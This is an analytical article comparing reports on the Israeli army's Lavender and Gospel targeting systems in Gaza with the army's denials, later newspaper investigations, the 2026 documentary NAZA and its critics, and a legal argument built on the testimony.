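In the 2024 statement, the army denied using any AI that picks out militants or estimates whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. This contradicts the officers, who said Lavender rated people from 1 to 100. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture about a tool for finding new terrorists, unless that tool was not Lavender and the army had stopped using it.

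In a longer explanation published in June 2024 and last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF denies that Lavender and the Gospel "autonomously select strike targets", but does not repeat its earlier denial. The six officers did not quite claim that the systems did this. They said people chose the threshold, checked the target's sex and approved the strike, so the newer denial could be true even if everything B. said is also true. The IDF acknowledges that the Gospel suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to look into. It describes Lavender only as a tool for organizing data about operatives, and does not say how a person gets into the database, how many people are in it or whether they have a score.

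The army also says Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The officers would partly agree, since somebody still had to approve each name, but they disagree with the army about what the approval involved. According to the explanation, a trained analyst must assess the intelligence independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must then approve the target. The tools cannot be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". This rule contradicts the reported approval to adopt the lists, which the officers said followed from the 90 percent result. Neither the 2024 statement nor the explanation mentions a sample or gives a minimum time for the analyst's work.

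The army's answer about junior operatives is more compatible with the officers' account. The army says any member of an organized armed group is a lawful target and that its legal policy "did not change during the course of the war". The law could have allowed it to kill foot soldiers all along, while its own rules reserved strikes on family homes for senior operatives. But the army rejects "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It also says most of its munitions are precision-guided, which doesn't answer the claim that it used unguided bombs on junior targets.

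### A limit on deaths or a level of authority

The army says its officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike and never by category. But two of Abraham's sources recalled a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative.

In a reply to The New York Times, the IDF (2025) said its regulations can require a more senior commander's approval when expected civilian harm passes a certain threshold, but whoever approves the strike must still judge whether the harm is proportionate. On this reading, 20 expected civilian deaths was the point at which a mid-ranking officer had to ask a superior, but he could still have been wrong to approve a strike expected to kill five civilians.

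The orders that Kingsley describes are compatible with this. The October 7 order authorized officers to risk up to 20 civilians, and from November 5 they needed special permission to endanger more than ten in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. But the dispute is about strikes below the threshold. The army says a commander weighed each one, whereas Abraham's sources said nobody did. The orders can't settle this, though records of individual decisions might.

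In the same reply, the army partly confirmed how officers estimated the number of people in a house. It acknowledged an "occasional reliance" on a neighborhood's general evacuation rate and said that more careful measures were unfeasible in some phases of the war. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that using such a model was routine. In one example he gives, the army hit a house in Gaza City on November 16, 2023, while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Because the area had largely emptied, the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians, but 52 people were inside, and the surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Lavender apparently wasn't involved in this strike, but the officers described the same method of estimating for the homes of people it had marked.

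### Procedure and practice

Elliott, the war crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts are mostly compatible. In his view, the army describes what its tools are for and how targeting should work, while the officers describe what people did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. Software the army built to help analysts became a way to validate targets, and commanders approved its suggestions with little deliberation.

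This is plausible for the human checks. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on a name, and Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. It is less convincing for the software. Elliott says both sides agree on what Lavender does, but he describes a machine that finds Palestinians who fit a model of a Hamas member, which is very close to what the army said it does not have.

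Elliott also compared the official procedure with the army's figures. The army announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, had estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza. Elliott assumed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time, which would have given each lawyer less than 17 minutes per target. This suggests haste, but it is weak evidence about Lavender, because the army was still using targets it had vetted before the war, and the reported approval to adopt the lists came more than a week later.

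Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, defend the army by pointing to later stages of review. According to Elliott, they argue that Lavender and the Gospel contribute only to a very preliminary part of the process, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then analyze the systems' recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. If this is right, B. could have accurately described spending 20 seconds on a name without knowing what happened to it afterwards.

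But reviewers can catch a mistaken identity only if they can see the evidence behind the identification. Former senior officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports did not show commanders whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. A lawyer who reads that a militant lives at a certain address can ask about the neighbors, but may have no reason to ask whether the militant's brother now has his phone.

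Brian Cox, a legal scholar and former military lawyer, attacked Elliott's analysis in the comments below it. He wrote that not every target needs a lawyer's review, because commanders also learn to apply the law, and that he had reviewed thousands of files in a much less intense war. He rejected Elliott's view that intelligence and operations staff should stay strictly separate, arguing that close cooperation between them reduces the risk to civilians. He thought the known facts were equally consistent with an army that cared about the law and used technology to comply with it. Above all, he objected to an accusation of widespread crimes that relied on unnamed sources whose credibility nobody outside the newsroom could test.

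Elliott replied that legal review matters because Israel cites it as evidence that its strikes are lawful. On the anonymous sources, he said he trusted the outlets' methods and that the army's statements supported many of their facts. His point about the army's statements is weak, because the army confirmed that Lavender exists but not that officers relied on it in the way the sources described. When Cox wrote in the spring of 2024, almost all the public evidence of that reliance came from six people who had spoken to one journalist.

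### What other newspapers found

The New York Times and The Washington Post published investigations within days of each other in December 2024. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the army's AI systems and obtained documents. Many or most of these sources are also anonymous, so some of them may have spoken to Abraham too, but the newspapers' reporting was separate from his.

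| Claim in the Lavender report | Kingsley | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rated people | Describes a database of suspected militants; no mention of a rating | Three people confirm a score for likely membership |
| It marked 37,000 people | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| A sample put the error rate at 10 percent | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Officers could rely on the list alone | Three officers say some units did | One soldier says this happened in some cases in the Gaza division |
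| The only check was the target's sex | Not addressed | One person says this was so at certain times |
| The check took 20 seconds | Not addressed | Vetting took from three minutes to five hours |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior operative | An order allowed officers to risk up to 20 | About 15, citing the Israeli group Breaking the Silence |
| Unguided bombs for junior operatives | Pilots used more of them as guidance kits ran low | Not addressed |

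Kingsley's description of Lavender is closer to the army's. Sixteen soldiers and officials told him about databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. The Post's sources support Abraham on the rating. The two descriptions are compatible because a database can contain a score, and most of the people who used Lavender may have seen it only as a place to look someone up.

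Both newspapers found that the checks varied. At least eight officers told Kingsley that verification differed from unit to unit, and some said they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in the armed wing. Two of the Post's sources said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Another source thought the cut was reasonable in wartime but complained that "they sometimes cut all the work". These accounts support the claim that some officers relied on Lavender alone, but not the impression Abraham's article can give that this became standard practice throughout the army.

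The Post's range of vetting times also makes B.'s 20 seconds look unusually short, though the range covers targets from the Gospel as well. The newspaper says about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory early in the war. If they had split 37,000 names equally, each soldier would have needed a little over six hours at three minutes per name, or about 77 eight-hour days at five hours per name. They could therefore have given the whole list a three-minute check, but could have given only a small part of it a five-hour check in the first weeks.

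In its January 2025 reply, the army said it was "currently unaware" of units that had treated a Lavender listing as enough on its own, and that doing so would breach its protocols. It added that the claim came from three officers, out of more than a hundred interviewees, and that these officers might not have known about later oversight. The comparison is misleading because many of the interviewees had no role in choosing targets. The reply was still more cautious than the April 2024 denial, since the army denied that the practice was policy but no longer ruled out that it had happened.

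The Associated Press investigation of February 2025, which the Irish Examiner published as *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, is less relevant to these claims. The reporters used internal documents, data and interviews. They found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after October 7, and described how faulty data and flawed algorithms can cause targeting errors. This is independent evidence that such errors occur, but it doesn't show how often Lavender made them.

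### Other counts of suspected militants

The figure of 37,000 has some support from outside the Lavender report. The Guardian had already reported in December 2023 that an army database held 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants, and the two figures may well describe the same records. But the Guardian's figure doesn't show that the army had cleared everyone on the list for attack.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified intelligence database that named more than 47,000 fighters from Hamas and Islamic Jihad. If there were that many in October 2023, a list of 37,000 could have been 90 percent right. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the lower pre-war estimates. But the database reflected what the army knew in May 2025, after 19 months of war, and could include new recruits and people the army had only recently identified. It listed about 8,900 of the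 fighters as dead or probably dead. B.'s statement that the army "took out thousands" fits that total, though the total also includes men who died in combat. Abraham co-wrote the August report, so it is not fully independent of his earlier work.

### The film and its critics

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor that premiered at the Venice Film Festival on September 10, 2026. In an article about the film, also titled *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had published some of the testimony almost immediately in +972, Local Call and The Guardian. It is unclear how many of the six Lavender officers are among the 24, so the film's witnesses may not all be new sources.

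The film makes a much stronger accusation than the 2024 article. Abraham and Szor argue that the mass killing of civilians was intentional and that the supposed target was often incidental. One officer told them about hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and approved the bombing anyway. The 2024 sources mostly said the army did not find out who was inside. Both accounts could be true of different strikes. Relying on an unchecked list is evidence of indifference to mistakes, but showing an intent to kill civilians takes other evidence, such as this officer's account.

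Judging by the army's rebuttal, the film seems largely to repeat the earlier claims about Lavender. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports that the army denied that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets that the army then struck. A person in the film claims that the army gave automatic authorization to risk 20 civilians for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander, and Ben Kimon quotes the army's denial that it ever did so.

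The IDF first responded on September 11, saying nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or even whether they had served. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* pointed out that hardly anyone had watched the film when Israel condemned it. By October the army had sent a representative to a screening, and its criticism became more specific. It said the filmmakers had not submitted their allegations for comment and had refused to provide a copy of the film. It argued that the film cited no directives or records and gave no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it described. The army also said the witnesses usually knew only the early intelligence stages and were guessing about the rest.

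That last point could explain some of the testimony, but not all of it. One of Abraham's 2024 sources said he had personally authorized strikes on hundreds of homes, and the officer in the film said he gave the clearance to bomb. Unless they exaggerated their roles, they took part in more than the early stages.

Other critics use Abraham's own reporting against him. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that, by his 2024 account, a strike still had to pass a collateral damage check after an officer approved the name. It argues that estimating civilian harm is not the same as targeting civilians. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, adds that software can reduce the harm by helping planners choose a weapon and a direction of attack.

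The critics are right that Lavender did not decide on its own who would die, and the article does not say it did. But the collateral damage check could not correct a mistake about the target. It estimated how many other people a strike would kill, so a strike on a civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked would have passed more easily if he lived alone.

Abraham and Szor say they concealed the soldiers' identities because the soldiers feared retaliation, and that the film is about orders and policies, not individual deviations. In The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' co-director Abraham clashes with Israeli journalist over Gazan deaths*, Abraham responded to the charge that the film lacked complexity by asking why the journalist hadn't broadcast something complex himself. His response is a reasonable complaint about Israeli coverage, but it doesn't tell viewers how much of the process each witness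 saw. Israeli filmmakers have since released a counter-documentary, *NAZA: The Real Story*, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut 'NAZA'*.

### A legal argument built on the testimony

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, argue in *Automating civilian harm* (2026) that Israel's use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Their argument depends heavily on press accounts. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak cites journalistic investigations for the data that Israel holds on Gaza's residents, and Woodcock says everyone above the threshold becomes a target for military strikes. If an analyst independently examined each person first, as the army maintains, Woodcock's claim would be wrong and the case for a systematic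 violation much weaker. She also says the army describes Lavender as a system to track down and target militants, a description the army has rejected in its published statements. Part of the argument does not depend on the six officers' accounts, because a statistical likeness to known militants does not establish that someone is a militant. The December 2024 investigations also support the claim that some units attacked people on little more than that likeness. But Rehak and Woodcock can show that the violations were systematic only if the officers are right about how widely the army allowed this.
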